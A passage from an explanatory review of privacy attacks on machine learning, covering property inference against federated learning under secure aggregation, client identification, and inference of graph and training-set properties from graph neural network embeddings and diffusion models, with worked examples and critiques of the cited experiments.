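The server can usually infer more than the participants can, because it receives every update separately. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a paper on jointly training intrusion detectors for oilfield networks, the server could estimate the mix of traffic classes in each site's data from the plain updates, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between estimate and truth. An operator would not want to disclose this mix, since it shows which attacks each site experiences.

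Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. In the typical construction, which *DisAgg* (2026) describes, each client rounds its numbers to integers and adds secret random masks that cancel in the total. Suppose three hospitals want to add 12, 5 and 20, keeping only the last two digits of every result. Their masks are 40, 85 and 75, which add up to 200, or 00. The server receives 52, 90 and 95, each of which looks random on its own. These add up to 237, or 37, which is the correct sum.

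In the oilfield system, each site splits its update into random shares for two servers. One server's shares gave a correlation of 0.00 with the site's true mix of classes. When the two servers pooled their shares, the full leak returned, so the protection depends on the servers not colluding.

With secure aggregation, the server is in much the same position as the attacker in the multi-party experiments of Melis and colleagues. It can't tell which participant a property came from, but it can still look for properties in the summed gradients. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) likewise found that a server could extract signals about the clients' data distribution from these sums.

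Summing also doesn't hide a client's change to a parameter that no other client changes. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a protocol that reveals an entry of the sum only if enough clients contributed to it. To do so, however, the protocol discloses to the server which entries each client changed. In a text model with word embeddings, those positions would reveal each client's vocabulary. The paper acknowledges that such positions can reveal sensitive properties and that its protocol doesn't protect against this.

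### Working out one client's property from many sums

Large systems save effort by calling on a random subset of clients in each round. This lets the server compare sums with different members. Suppose the server has a scoring rule that gives an update about 2 if the client's data have the property and about 0 if they don't, and suppose that the score of a sum equals the sum of the scores. Three clients train a model, two at a time (the numbers are invented):

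| Round | Clients taking part | Score of the summed update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 2.1 |
| 2 | A and C | 0.1 |
| 3 | B and C | 1.9 |

These are three equations with three unknowns. B's score is (2.1 + 1.9 − 0.1) / 2 = 1.95, A's is 0.15 and C's is −0.05, so B has the property. The server followed the protocol and broke no encryption, so the clients can't detect the attack.

In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) solved such equations for every model parameter to estimate each client's whole average update. They reconstructed who took part in which round from usage logs that record how often each device trained over a stretch of rounds, so the server doesn't need to know this in advance. They then tried to use updates to a gender classifier to infer whether a client's photos included people of a certain race. Half of the target's 32 photos showed people of that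 race. The AUC fell quickly on the plain sums as the number of users grew, but stayed high on the separated updates. In their main threat model, the server can also keep the joint model fixed between rounds, which makes a client's updates more alike.

In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) came closer to the toy example by solving for one score per client instead of thousands of parameters. Small errors in thousands of recovered parameters can add up when a classifier combines them. Their method, PROLIN, has four steps.

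1. **Train a scoring rule for each round.** The server takes that round's joint model and computes updates on auxiliary data, some with the property and some without. It fits a logistic regression to tell them apart. The core of this classifier is a weighted sum of the numbers in an update u, written g(u) = w · u, so g(u_A + u_B) = g(u_A) + g(u_B).
2. **Measure the spread of the scores.** Auxiliary updates that the server kept aside give one bell curve of scores with the property and another without it. The more the curves overlap, the less the server should trust that round.
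3. **Estimate each client's average score.** Every round supplies one equation, as in the table. The server solves them all together with ridge regression, a version of least squares that keeps noisy estimates from becoming too large, and gives reliable rounds more weight.
4. **Choose the most likely labels.** The server searches for the set of yes-or-no answers, one per client, that best fits the sums, the average scores and the bell curves.

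The attack ultimately assigns a label to a client. The server needs auxiliary data similar to the clients' own and a record of which clients took part in each round. It normally has this record because it selects the clients.

In the main experiments, five of the 50 clients had the property. Ten random clients took part in each of 300 rounds, so the server had 300 equations for 50 unknown scores. It needed about 100 rounds to get good results. Kerkouche and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Accusing all 50 clients of having the property would score 0.18. In its least favourable setting, PROLIN scored 0.69, compared with 0.56 for a version of the method of Lam and colleagues. The older method did better in some settings, with a perfect score in one where PROLIN scored 0.76. With 200 clients, that perfect score fell to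 0.21, while PROLIN's score fell less.

These results concern attribution more than property inference in the usual sense. The properties were whether a client had one particular record, which is membership inference, and whether a client was sabotaging the training, for instance by reversing the sign of its update. Reversing an update changes it far more than a higher share of women in the client's data would. The clients' records were also a random split of one dataset, whereas real hospitals differ in many ways that could disturb the scores. The method should work for any property that a linear score can detect, but these experiments do not show that it can recover a proportion.

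If the same clients take part in every round, every round gives the same equation, and the server cannot isolate any one client's gradient. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), which describes a joint project of pharmaceutical companies, argues that a company could learn that someone had used a certain training sample, but not who, as long as every company took part in every round. Full participation is impractical with thousands of phones. *Armadillo* (2025) mentions a proposal to partition the clients into groups whose members always train together, so that the server can isolate a group's total but no individual's.

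### Attackers who interfere

A server that deviates from the protocol doesn't need hundreds of rounds. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients, however many clients there are. The server can choose models that suppress every update except the target's, so the sum almost equals the target's update. Clients can detect this by checking that they all received the same model. Armadillo has each client send a short fingerprint of its model for this purpose.

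A participant can poison the joint model by training on deliberately misleading data. The survey *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack in which a participant distorts the model's decision boundary for records with the property. Honest participants' updates should then change more noticeably when such records appear, so the attacker can infer whether and when they do. *Property Inference from Poisoning* and *SNAP* (2022) apply the same idea to ordinary training on pooled data, where the attacker contributes some of the records and examines only the finished model.

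### Defences for shared updates

Melis and colleagues tested several ways of making updates less revealing. They tested two of these on the student reviews with only two parties, so those results describe the gradients themselves, not the effect of summing them over many participants.

One possible defense is to share only part of the gradient. When the parties exchanged 10% of it instead of all of it, the AUC for inferring whether authors came from the Antwerp region fell from 0.93 to 0.84. For the author's gender, the AUC fell only from 0.93 to 0.90. A property probably affects many parameters, so a tenth of them still contains plenty of evidence.

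Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal features during training, made the attack stronger. The AUC for the region rose from 0.94 with 10% of the features off to 0.99 with 90% off. Melis and colleagues think dropout forces the remaining features to be more informative and makes the participants' updates differ more.

They also tried limiting the vocabulary to common words, but measured the effect only on membership inference. Cutting the vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500 reduced the attack's precision from 0.94 to 0.82 and the joint model's AUC from 0.91 to 0.84.

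They tested participant-level differential privacy as a defence with many participants. It adds enough noise to hide any one participant's entire contribution. In theory this limits all of their attacks, but the gender classifier failed to learn with any number of participants they tried, up to 30. The dilution formula explains why. One participant's share of an average is about 1/K, so the noise has to be of a similar size. That much noise is tolerable with thousands of participants, but with 30 it obscures what the model is supposed to learn.

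### Recognising a client is a different target

Several papers from 2026 study whether a server can recognise which client sent an update. This is easy to confuse with property inference, but a server could recognise all of a client's updates without learning anything about its data, or learn that some client has mostly female patients without knowing which client it is. In source inference, as described in *Source Inference Attacks* (2023), the server already knows a training record and tries to find out which client holds it.

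*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (Akarma, Syed and colleagues, 2026) tested client identification on motion-sensor data divided among ten clients. The server had access to each client's update separately. It trained classifiers on updates from the first eight rounds, labelled by sender, and applied them to updates from later rounds. Without a defence, the classifiers identified the right client almost 100% of the time.

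Clipping, which shortens any update above a certain length, reduced the attack's accuracy to 12.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With noise added as well, accuracy was between about 15% and 16%. The effect of clipping is puzzling because clipping changes only an update's length, and the attacker already rescaled every update to the same length before classifying it. Clipping could still affect the attack by changing how the joint model trains, but that model was just as accurate with clipping as without. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on clipping for anonymity.

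*IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) tested both targets in one system. Each of 200 clients chooses how much noise to add to its own updates. A separate service shuffles the updates to hide their senders, but the server still learns how noisy each one is so it can give the cleaner ones more weight. The server can use the same information to train a denoiser, a model that estimates the original update from the noisy one.

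Denoising raised the accuracy of linking a client's updates across rounds from 18% to 76%. For property inference, the server instead tried to infer a broad attribute of a client's data, such as whether a household used electricity mainly by day or by night. It was right 78% of the time without shuffling and 69% with it. Clients that chose little noise were the most exposed. Without shuffling, the server was right about them 81% of the time, compared with 41% for clients that chose the most noise.

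Riya and colleagues propose a defence that shuffles each parameter separately among clients with similar noise levels. If two clients send (1, 4) and (2, 3), the server might receive (1, 3) and (2, 4). Shuffling reduced attribute inference accuracy to 33%, which they call near random. That would be correct if there were three equally common categories. The defence needs several clients at each noise level, since a client alone in its group has no other client to swap with. Shuffling doesn't change the sum, which is (3, 7) in this example, so the joint model learns as before, but the server can still look for properties of the group as a whole.

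## Embeddings of whole graphs

An attacker has to take part in training or run the server to see gradients. Embeddings can leak information after training, because the finished model computes one for every new input. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on graphs such as molecules and proteins in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*. They could often infer from a single embedding whether the original graph was large or small.

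The attacker sees one graph's embedding, a single vector that the graph's owner has shared. The attacker also has auxiliary graphs of the same kind and black-box access to the embedding model. The attack needs only one classifier, which labels one graph's embedding at a time, and no shadow models. Zhang and colleagues also call their attack property inference, although the property belongs to that graph and not to the training set.

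Graph owners share embeddings partly because compressing a whole graph into one vector seems to remove the sensitive details. A company might upload its embeddings to Google's Embedding Projector, a tool for displaying them, or compute them locally and send them to a cloud service for the rest of the analysis. If the graph represents an unreleased drug molecule, even its size and shape may be trade secrets.

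### Message passing in a water molecule

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge connects two nodes. In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges. Water has three nodes and two edges, because its oxygen atom is bonded to two hydrogen atoms.

Zhang and colleagues tried to infer five properties of a graph. Two are the number of nodes, n, and the number of edges, m. The third is density, the share of possible edges that exist:

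density = 2m / (n(n − 1)).

For water this is 4/6, or two of the three possible bonds. The diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two nodes that are farthest apart. For water it is 2, from one hydrogen atom to the other. The radius is the distance from the most central node to the node farthest from it, which is 1 for water.

A graph neural network computes a vector for each node by message passing. In each round, every node collects its neighbours' vectors and combines them with its own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write a round as

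new h_v = COMBINE(h_v, AGGREGATE(h_u for every neighbour u of v)),

where h_v is the current vector of node v. Real networks apply learned weights in these steps. For a hand calculation, let AGGREGATE add up the neighbours' vectors and let COMBINE add the result to the node's own vector. Each hydrogen atom starts as (1, 0) and the oxygen atom as (0, 1).

| Atom | Starting vector | Sum of neighbours | After one round |
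|---|---|---|---|
| First hydrogen | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Oxygen | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Second hydrogen | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

After one round, each vector describes an atom and its direct neighbours. A second round changes the first hydrogen's vector to (1, 1) + (2, 1) = (3, 2), which also depends on the second hydrogen, two bonds away. Each further round extends the reach by one bond.

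### From node vectors to one vector

Pooling turns the node vectors into a single embedding for the whole graph. The simplest methods add or average the vectors. After one round, the sum for water is (4, 3) and the mean is (4/3, 1).

The sum already reveals the size of the molecule. The two numbers in the sum add up to 7, which is the number of atoms plus twice the number of bonds. An attacker who knows that the molecule is connected and has no rings can infer that n atoms have n − 1 bonds, and solve n + 2(n − 1) = 7 to get n = 3.

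Averaging can hide the number of nodes in a graph. Suppose a network averages the neighbours' vectors in each round and averages again when it pools. If every node is a carbon atom with the value 1, each node adds an average message of 1 to its own value and ends the round with 2. The pooled embedding is also 2, whether the graph is a pair of atoms or a ring of six. Xu and colleagues proved that a mean preserves the proportions of different elements in a collection but not their number. They also tested networks on graphs from Reddit in which all nodes had the same starting value. With two classes of graph, the networks that averaged messages were right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, while a network that summed them reached 92.4%.

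When the nodes differ, their proportions can still reveal the graph's size. Hydrogen makes up 80% of the atoms in methane (one carbon and four hydrogens), 75% in ethane and 73% in propane. An attacker who knows that a molecule is an alkane could work out its size from the average over its atoms.

DiffPool and MinCutPool, the other two pooling methods in the experiments, first merge the nodes into clusters. If S records how far each node belongs to each cluster, H contains the node vectors and A records the edges, the smaller graph has

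H′ = Sᵀ H and A′ = Sᵀ A S.

If water's two hydrogen atoms form one cluster and the oxygen forms another, the cluster vectors are (2, 2) and (2, 1), and an edge of weight 2 connects the clusters. Because this step adds up vectors and edges, it can preserve information about how many there were. In the experiments, both methods merged the nodes twice and then averaged the remaining clusters, which may have removed some of that information.

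### How the attack works

The auxiliary graphs are cheap to label, since a program can compute all five properties from the graphs themselves. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker submits each auxiliary graph to the embedding model and records the vector it returns, which had 192 numbers in the experiments.
2. The attacker divides the range of each property into k bins, with k equal to 2, 4, 6 or 8, and labels each vector with the bins its graph falls into.
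3. The attacker trains a neural network on these labelled vectors. The network has a shared trunk, E, and a separate output layer, M_p, for each property p.
4. The attacker feeds the target's embedding to the network and reads off one bin for each property.

Training minimises the total classification loss over all auxiliary graphs and all properties,

Σ_G Σ_p L(M_p(E(H_G)), p_G),

where H_G is the embedding of graph G and p_G is the correct bin. A shared trunk makes sense because the properties are related. For instance, graphs with more nodes usually have more edges.

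The attack takes far less computation than attacks on network weights because the real embedding model produces the training examples. The attacker used 30% of the 1,178 protein graphs in the DD data set as auxiliary data, which gave about 350 vectors to train on.

### What the embeddings revealed

The best reported result was for the number of nodes in the DD graphs. With DiffPool and two bins, the attack chose the right bin 90.4% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 89%), compared with 50% for random guessing. Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores the embedding and always chooses the bin containing the auxiliary graphs' average number of nodes. It scored 54.1%, so the two bins must have held similar numbers of target graphs, and always choosing the more common bin can't explain the 90.4%.

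The accuracy for density is harder to judge. According to the paper, the density bins divide the range from 0 to 1, so with two bins the boundary would be 0.5. A graph with DD's average of 284 nodes and 716 edges has a density of only about 0.018. An attacker could therefore answer "low" every time and almost always be right, so the accuracy for density means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of that strategy.

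Accuracy fell as the number of bins grew, as expected for a harder question. The attack also worked for diameter and radius in most settings. It was usually weakest with mean pooling, where it was sometimes little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that averaging loses structural information, which fits the carbon example, especially since their networks also averaged the neighbours' vectors. But mean pooling isn't a general defence. A separate attack in the same paper, which tried to infer whether a graph contained a given large subgraph, usually worked best with mean pooling, with an AUC of up to 0.98 on DD.

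Zhang and colleagues also trained the attack on one set of molecules and tested it on another, and it still worked. However, the paired data sets are very similar, which weakens the evidence that the attack transfers. The graphs in OVCAR-8H have 46.67 nodes and 48.70 edges on average, and those in its partner, MOLT-4H, have 46.70 and 48.74. NCI1 and PC3 differ somewhat more, with averages of about 30 and 26 nodes. An attacker without such similar data might do much worse.

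As a defence, the owner can add random noise to every number in the embedding before sharing it. The researchers drew the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has the density

(1 / 2β) e^(−|x| / β),

so a larger β means more noise. As β increased, the attack on density became less accurate, but so did the classification task that the embedding was meant for. They report that a noise level of 2 greatly weakened the attack while costing the task little accuracy, but this example concerns the subgraph attack. It doesn't establish that the same level would hide a graph's size.

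### Properties of an input and properties of a training set

Zhang and colleagues trained the embedding model on 40% of the graphs in each data set, gave the attacker another 30% as auxiliary data and used the remaining 30% as targets. The embedding model had never trained on the target graphs, so the attack recovered a property of an input. The rival hospital could not use it to learn who was in the training data.

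Suppose a drug company trains an embedding model only on public molecules and then uses it to compute the embedding of a secret one. Anyone who obtains that embedding may be able to infer the size of the secret molecule. Training the model with differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, because it protects only the training records, which are already public.

Later papers have blurred this distinction. *Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2022), whose attacks infer facts about groups of nodes from node vectors, describes the earlier attack as recovering the number of nodes and edges "of the training graph". *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also lists it among attacks on the properties of training graphs.

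The two kinds of property are the same if the owner shares the embedding of a graph that the model was trained on. If the owner published the embeddings of all the training graphs, an attacker could estimate the size of each graph and average the results. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and the attack's accuracy could differ on training graphs.

Suri and Evans inferred a statistic of the training graph itself. They removed nodes with many or few edges from a large graph until the average number of edges per node reached a chosen value between 9 and 17. A meta-classifier then predicted this average from a model trained on the resulting graph. Because the meta-classifier takes a trained model as input, the attacker again needs shadow models.

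### Reading the training set from generated graphs

Attackers can avoid both shadow models and a meta-classifier if the target model generates graphs. Wang and colleagues attacked graph diffusion models, which companies might use to design new molecules. During training, a program gradually adds noise to real graphs while a neural network learns to reverse the process. The trained model then turns noise into new graphs that resemble the training graphs.

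The attacker generates 1,000 graphs with the model, computes their average density or average degree (the number of edges at a node), and uses the result as an estimate for the training set. This requires no auxiliary data or training. It works because a good generator has to reproduce the statistics of its training data.

Wang and colleagues tested three diffusion models on six data sets. The table gives the largest error among the three models, with its size relative to the true value in brackets.

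| Training graphs | True average degree | Largest error | True average density | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 1.093 | 0.139 (13%) | 0.070 | 0.026 (37%) |
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 1.939 | 0.258 (13%) | 0.075 | 0.014 (19%) |
| Ego-small (citations) | 2.000 | 0.162 (8%) | 0.487 | 0.024 (5%) |
| IMDB-BINARY (social) | 4.850 | 0.190 (4%) | 0.219 | 0.029 (13%) |
| IMDB-MULTI (social) | 5.266 | 0.249 (5%) | 0.309 | 0.022 (7%) |
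| QM9 (molecules) | 4.136 | 0.312 (8%) | 0.260 | 0.049 (19%) |

The best estimates were much closer. For IMDB-MULTI, the graphs from a model called EDP-GNN gave an average degree within 0.005 of the true value. The paper puts all relative errors below 7.5% for degree and 18.8% for density, but these percentages belong to the largest absolute errors, both on QM9. The relative errors on MUTAG are larger because its true values are so small. (The "degrees" in the paper also seem to count each edge only once, since the ENZYMES graphs have about 1.9 edges per node and each edge has two ends. This doesn't affect the relative errors.)

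The attack can also recover how a property varies within the training set. Wang and colleagues divided the range of densities into five parts and estimated the share of training graphs in each, and did the same for degree. On IMDB-BINARY, every estimate was within 0.028 of the true share for density and within 0.014 for degree. If the training set were a company's private collection of molecules, these shares would expose much more about it than a single average.

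These experiments do not show how much the attacker learns from the model. The training graphs were a random 70% of each public data set, so the other graphs in the same data set would have given similar averages without any attack. The estimates tracked the true values across the six data sets, whose average densities range from 0.07 to 0.49, but an attacker who knows whether a model generates molecules or social networks could already guess part of that difference. A stricter test would train models on collections of the same kind of graph with different densities and check whether the estimates change to match.

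## Node embeddings in graph neural networks

Zhang and colleagues used a graph's embedding to infer a property of that graph, which was not part of the training data. Before pooling, a graph neural network computes a vector for every node by message passing. Wang and Wang used these node embeddings to infer a property of the training graph, such as whether a social network has more male than female users.

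After training, the owner releases one vector for each node of the training graph, and the attacker sees these vectors. The attacker wants to infer a property of the training set, and has auxiliary data for which that property is known, either from another part of the same network or from a different one. The attacker trains several hundred graph neural networks on samples of this data, and also trains one classifier that labels a whole graph at a time.

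### Groups of nodes and groups of links

Wang and Wang study two kinds of group property. A node property compares the sizes of two groups of nodes, and a link property compares the numbers of two kinds of links. Suppose a network has two women, Ann and Beth, and three men, Carl, Dan and Ed. The friendships are Ann–Beth, Beth–Carl and Carl–Dan. This network has more men than women, and it has more same-gender links (two) than mixed ones (one).

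Link properties can be commercially sensitive. *Can Graph Neural Networks Expose Training Data Properties?* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a recommendation model trained on its product network. A competitor who learns which kinds of products customers buy together could work out which items the company promotes together.

Wang and Wang tested one node property and one link property on each of three networks.

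| Network | Nodes | Links | What the model predicts | Node property | Link property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec (Slovak social network) | 45,036 | 170,964 | Whether a profile is public | More men than women | More same-gender than mixed links |
| Facebook | 4,039 | 88,234 | A user's education | More men than women | More same-gender than mixed links |
| Pubmed (papers on diabetes) | 19,717 | 44,338 | A paper's category | More papers with the word "insulin" than without | More links between "insulin" papers than between "streptozotocin" papers |

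The Facebook data record gender only as two anonymous codes. Wang and Wang guessed which code meant "male" from how common each code was, and their paper is inconsistent about which gender is in the majority. This does not affect the attack, which only has to distinguish the two groups.

The attacks targeted three architectures that differ in how a node combines its neighbours' vectors. A graph convolutional network (GCN) uses all the neighbours, GraphSAGE uses a random sample of them, and a graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each one. Most of the models had two hidden layers, each producing 64 numbers per node.

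### Six threat models

The attacker may hold a partial graph (a piece of the target's training graph), a shadow graph (a separate network), or both. Combining these three cases with two kinds of access gives six threat models, numbered A₁ to A₆ in the paper.

| Auxiliary data | White-box access (node embeddings) | Black-box access (class probabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial graph | A₁ | A₂ |
| Shadow graph | A₃ | A₄ |
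| Both | A₅ | A₆ |

The two kinds of access are unusual. White-box access normally means the attacker can read the model's parameters, which stay the same whatever the input. Wang and Wang call the node embeddings "parameters", but the model computes node embeddings from a particular graph. An attacker who downloaded the model would get its weights but could not compute the embeddings of the training nodes without the training graph.

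Black-box access is just as demanding. The attacker needs the class probabilities for every node in the training graph. Someone who can only submit inputs to a web service would already have to know the graph to get them, so the owner has to release them. Wang and Wang suggest that the owner might upload the embeddings to a visualisation service or send the probabilities to an outside company that solves optimisation problems.

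### How the attack works

1. The attacker samples many subgraphs from the auxiliary data, half with the property and half without.
2. The attacker trains a network with the target's architecture on each subgraph.
3. From each trained network, the attacker records the embeddings of the subgraph's own nodes at one or more layers.
4. The attacker shortens each embedding to a single number, such as its largest value, and writes these numbers in a list with one entry per node.
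5. If the target's list has a different length, the attacker converts all the lists to a common length.
6. The attacker trains a classifier on the labelled lists and applies it to the target's list.

For black-box access, the attacker skips the pooling and lists every node's class probabilities. An alternative is to summarise how decided the model is about each node. With ℓ classes and probabilities p₁ to p_ℓ, this is

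p_diff = (1 / ℓ(ℓ − 1)) Σ |pᵢ − pⱼ|,

summed over all ordered pairs of different classes. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.8, and an even split gives 0. Listing all the probabilities worked about as well or up to 7 percentage points better.

In Wang and Wang's white-box attack, the attacker trains the target's architecture on every sampled subgraph. Wang and Wang write that the attack needs no shadow models because the attacker has access to the target, but the trained networks are shadow models by the usual definition. The attack therefore saves no training compared with the black-box version.

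The fourth step has a more serious problem because its output depends on the order in which the nodes are stored. Suppose a graph has three nodes with the embeddings (1, 5), (2, 3) and (4, 0). Taking the largest number in each gives (5, 3, 4), but if a program stores the third node first, the same graph gives (4, 5, 3). Interchangeable neurons cause the same problem for flattened weights. The paper does not state a fixed order for the nodes, and even with one, the hundredth entry would usually describe different people in two different subgraphs.

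The usual form of max pooling would avoid this by taking the largest value across nodes instead of within each node. In the example, it gives (4, 5) regardless of the order of the nodes. It would also produce 64 numbers for a graph of any size, so the fifth step would be unnecessary.

An ordinary classifier can still learn something from an unordered list. If the property shifts the values of most nodes, each position provides a little evidence, which adds up over thousands of entries. But the order could also reveal the property. For instance, if the sampling program stored all the men before all the women, the point where the values change would show how many men there are.

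### Results with part of the same network

For the partial-graph attacks, Wang and Wang sampled 1,000 subgraphs from each network. Each subgraph contained 20% of the network for Pokec, 25% for Facebook and 30% for Pubmed. For each network, they used 700 subgraphs to train the attack and the other 300 as targets.

The attacks were 62% to 100% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Node properties were usually easier to infer than link properties. When the attacker had black-box access and held only 20% of the training graph, accuracy was 90% to 100% for node properties and 72% to 92% for link properties. Wang and Wang suggest that link properties are harder to infer because the attacker has to learn about both the groups and the connections between them.

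White-box and black-box access gave nearly the same accuracy, but the comparison is limited because the white-box attack reduces the 64 numbers in a layer to one per node, while the black-box attack keeps two or three probabilities. An attack that used more of each embedding might do better than one limited to the probabilities.

The targets also don't quite match the definition of a partial graph, in which the attacker holds a piece of the target's training graph. In the experiment, the training and target subgraphs had no links in common and shared only 3% to 5% of their nodes, so the attacker held a different piece of the same larger network. This is a weaker assumption than the definition makes, so the high accuracy is more impressive.

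However, it is unclear how the researchers obtained the subgraphs. Pokec has 0.76 men for every woman, so men make up about 43% of its users. In random samples of 9,000 users, the share of men would vary by only about half a percentage point. Such a sample would almost never contain more men than women, yet half of the subgraphs did. The sampling must have favoured one gender, perhaps by following links within communities or by selecting users deliberately. Either method could change other features of the subgraph, such as its density, and the classifier might have learned to recognise those instead of the gender ratio.

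Two random samples with 20% of the nodes each would also share far more than 3% of their nodes, so the training and target subgraphs probably came from largely separate regions of the network. But the hundreds of large subgraphs within each region must have overlapped heavily. The accuracies are therefore less precise than they would be with 300 independent targets.

Wang and Wang checked whether the shared nodes mattered by splitting each network's nodes into two separate sets, one for training subgraphs and one for targets. Accuracy was then between 66% and 100%, never more than 9 percentage points from the earlier results. But after the split they couldn't find enough subgraphs both with and without the property, so they added random links until they had equal numbers of each. Adding links can change whether same-gender links are in the majority, but it can't turn a mostly female network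 into a mostly male one. If one class of subgraph received more added links than the other, the classifier could also have detected the additions.

### Group sizes and network depth

The attack worked best when one group was much larger than the other. The table shows white-box accuracy in percent on Facebook for different ratios of men to women.

| Target | 1:1 | 1:2 | 1:3 | 1:4 | 1:5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
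| GCN | 67 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GraphSAGE | 56 | 78 | 82 | 89 | 100 |
| GAT | 50 | 66 | 72 | 77 | 80 |

Wang and Wang write that accuracy never exceeded 60% with equal groups, but their table lists 67% for the GCN. The other five results at this ratio, including those with black-box access, were between 44% and 56%. An attacker could thus learn that a network is heavily male or female, but would struggle to tell which gender has a narrow majority. Wang and Wang define the property as "more men than women", so the attacker has to tell this when the groups are close in size.

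Deeper networks leaked less. When the researchers increased the number of hidden layers from two to eight on Pokec, the attack's accuracy against the GAT fell to about 50%. They had expected larger models to leak more, as Parisot and colleagues had expected for image classifiers. Leakage probably fell because each extra layer mixes in vectors from nodes one link further away, which makes the embeddings of different nodes more alike. If they become too alike, the network also gets worse at classifying nodes, so depth would only be a useful defence if the model still did its own task well.

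### Results with a different network

An attacker with only a shadow graph did much worse. Wang and Wang report accuracies between 52% and 72% against GCNs. The following table shows the white-box results on node properties for attacks that use the first layer's embeddings.

| Attacker's network | Target: Pokec | Target: Facebook | Target: Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec | – | 66% | 71% |
| Facebook | 54% | – | 59% |
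| Pubmed | 61% | 54% | – |

The best result, 72%, came from a black-box attack on Pubmed by an attacker who had only Pokec data. This is strange because the classifier had learned to separate mostly male networks from mostly female ones, and then had to decide whether most papers in a citation network mention insulin. Matching "male" with "insulin" rather than with its absence is arbitrary. If the researchers had defined the Pubmed property the other way round, the same classifier would have scored 28%.

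Wang and Wang explain that the features of the two networks happen to have similar distributions. That may be true, but an attacker would need to know the target's property to discover whether the labels are reversed.

The lists also had different lengths, because the subgraphs had different numbers of nodes. Wang and Wang tried four ways of aligning them and recommend t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data as points in two dimensions. It is designed to keep similar items close together, but the direction of the axes has no fixed meaning. If the attacker draws the training lists and the target lists separately, positions in the two drawings may not correspond.

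Running t-SNE on all the lists together would solve this, and the paper describes projecting both sets into the same space. But t-SNE starts from distances between lists, which are undefined when the lists have different lengths, and the paper does not explain how it handles this. In a joint projection, the position of every point also depends on the 300 target lists. A real attacker would normally have one target, so the projection would contain no clusters of other targets to help separate the two classes.

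Another reason for caution is that, apart from one misprint, none of the 72 white-box accuracies for node properties in the full results is below 50%. These cover three architectures, six pairs of networks and four alignment methods. If some of the classifiers had learned nothing useful, about half of those should have scored slightly below 50% by chance. Choosing the best of several variants could produce this pattern, and the researchers did report the best choice of layers for the partial-graph attack. If so, accuracies of 54% or 57% are weak evidence that anything transfers between networks.

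When the attacker combined local and foreign subgraphs, accuracy rose with the share that came from the target's own network. With at least four local subgraphs for every foreign one, accuracy approached 100% for the node property on a Pokec GCN. Purely local data gave even higher accuracy. Because the total was always 700 subgraphs, each foreign subgraph replaced a local one, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker who already has local data should discard foreign data.

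### A stricter rerun

Yuan and colleagues later used the attack as a baseline for their own faster method. They split each of the three networks into two communities, gave the attacker one community and sampled the targets from the other. The next table compares their results for GraphSAGE with those of Wang and Wang, in percent. It leaves out the Pubmed link property because the two papers define it differently. In both experiments, the attacker's subgraphs and the target subgraphs shared no nodes.

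| Property | Wang and Wang | The same attack in the rerun | Yuan and colleagues' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec: more men | 99 | 58.6 | 61.4 |
| Facebook: more men | 92 | 60.7 | 71.4 |
| Pubmed: more "insulin" papers | 97 | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| Pokec: more same-gender links | 83 | 54.7 | 58.8 |
| Facebook: more same-gender links | 88 | 56.1 | 61.5 |

The decline is large, especially on Pokec, where an almost perfect attack became little better than guessing. There are at least two possible explanations: splitting the network by community may make the attacker's data less like the target's, or the two attacks may have used different information. Yuan and colleagues define white-box access as knowing the architecture and parameters, so their version may have used the model's weights instead of its node embeddings. If so, the comparison suggests that releasing embeddings of the training nodes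 is much riskier than releasing the model alone. Running both versions on the same subgraphs would show which explanation is right.

Their own method reduces the cost of shadow models. Instead of training hundreds, the attacker trains a few and estimates how each would change if some nodes and links were missing. The estimate takes a single step from the trained parameters θ:

θ_new ≈ θ − H⁻¹ g,

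where g is the gradient of the loss on the reduced graph and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly that gradient changes.

A model with one parameter shows why this works. Suppose a hospital predicts the same length of stay for everyone, and its three patients stayed 2, 2 and 5 days. With half the squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average, 3. If we remove the 5-day patient, the gradient at 3 is (3 − 2) + (3 − 2) = 2, and the second derivative is also 2. The new estimate is 3 − 2/2 = 2, exactly the average of the remaining stays.

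For a neural network, the step is only approximate, because removing a node also changes the vectors of its neighbours. In a two-layer network, it affects every node within two links. Under simplifying assumptions, Yuan and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the square of the number of removed nodes plus twice the number of affected ones. Their method selects changes that keep this number low while making the resulting graphs as different as possible.

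Across six properties, the newer attack trained about 67 models on average, compared with 700 for the older attacks. It ran 6.5 times as fast as the best older attack, with an average accuracy of 69.0% against 67.3%. Its main benefit is therefore that it needs less computation, since it is still far from reliable.

### Why node embeddings reveal groups

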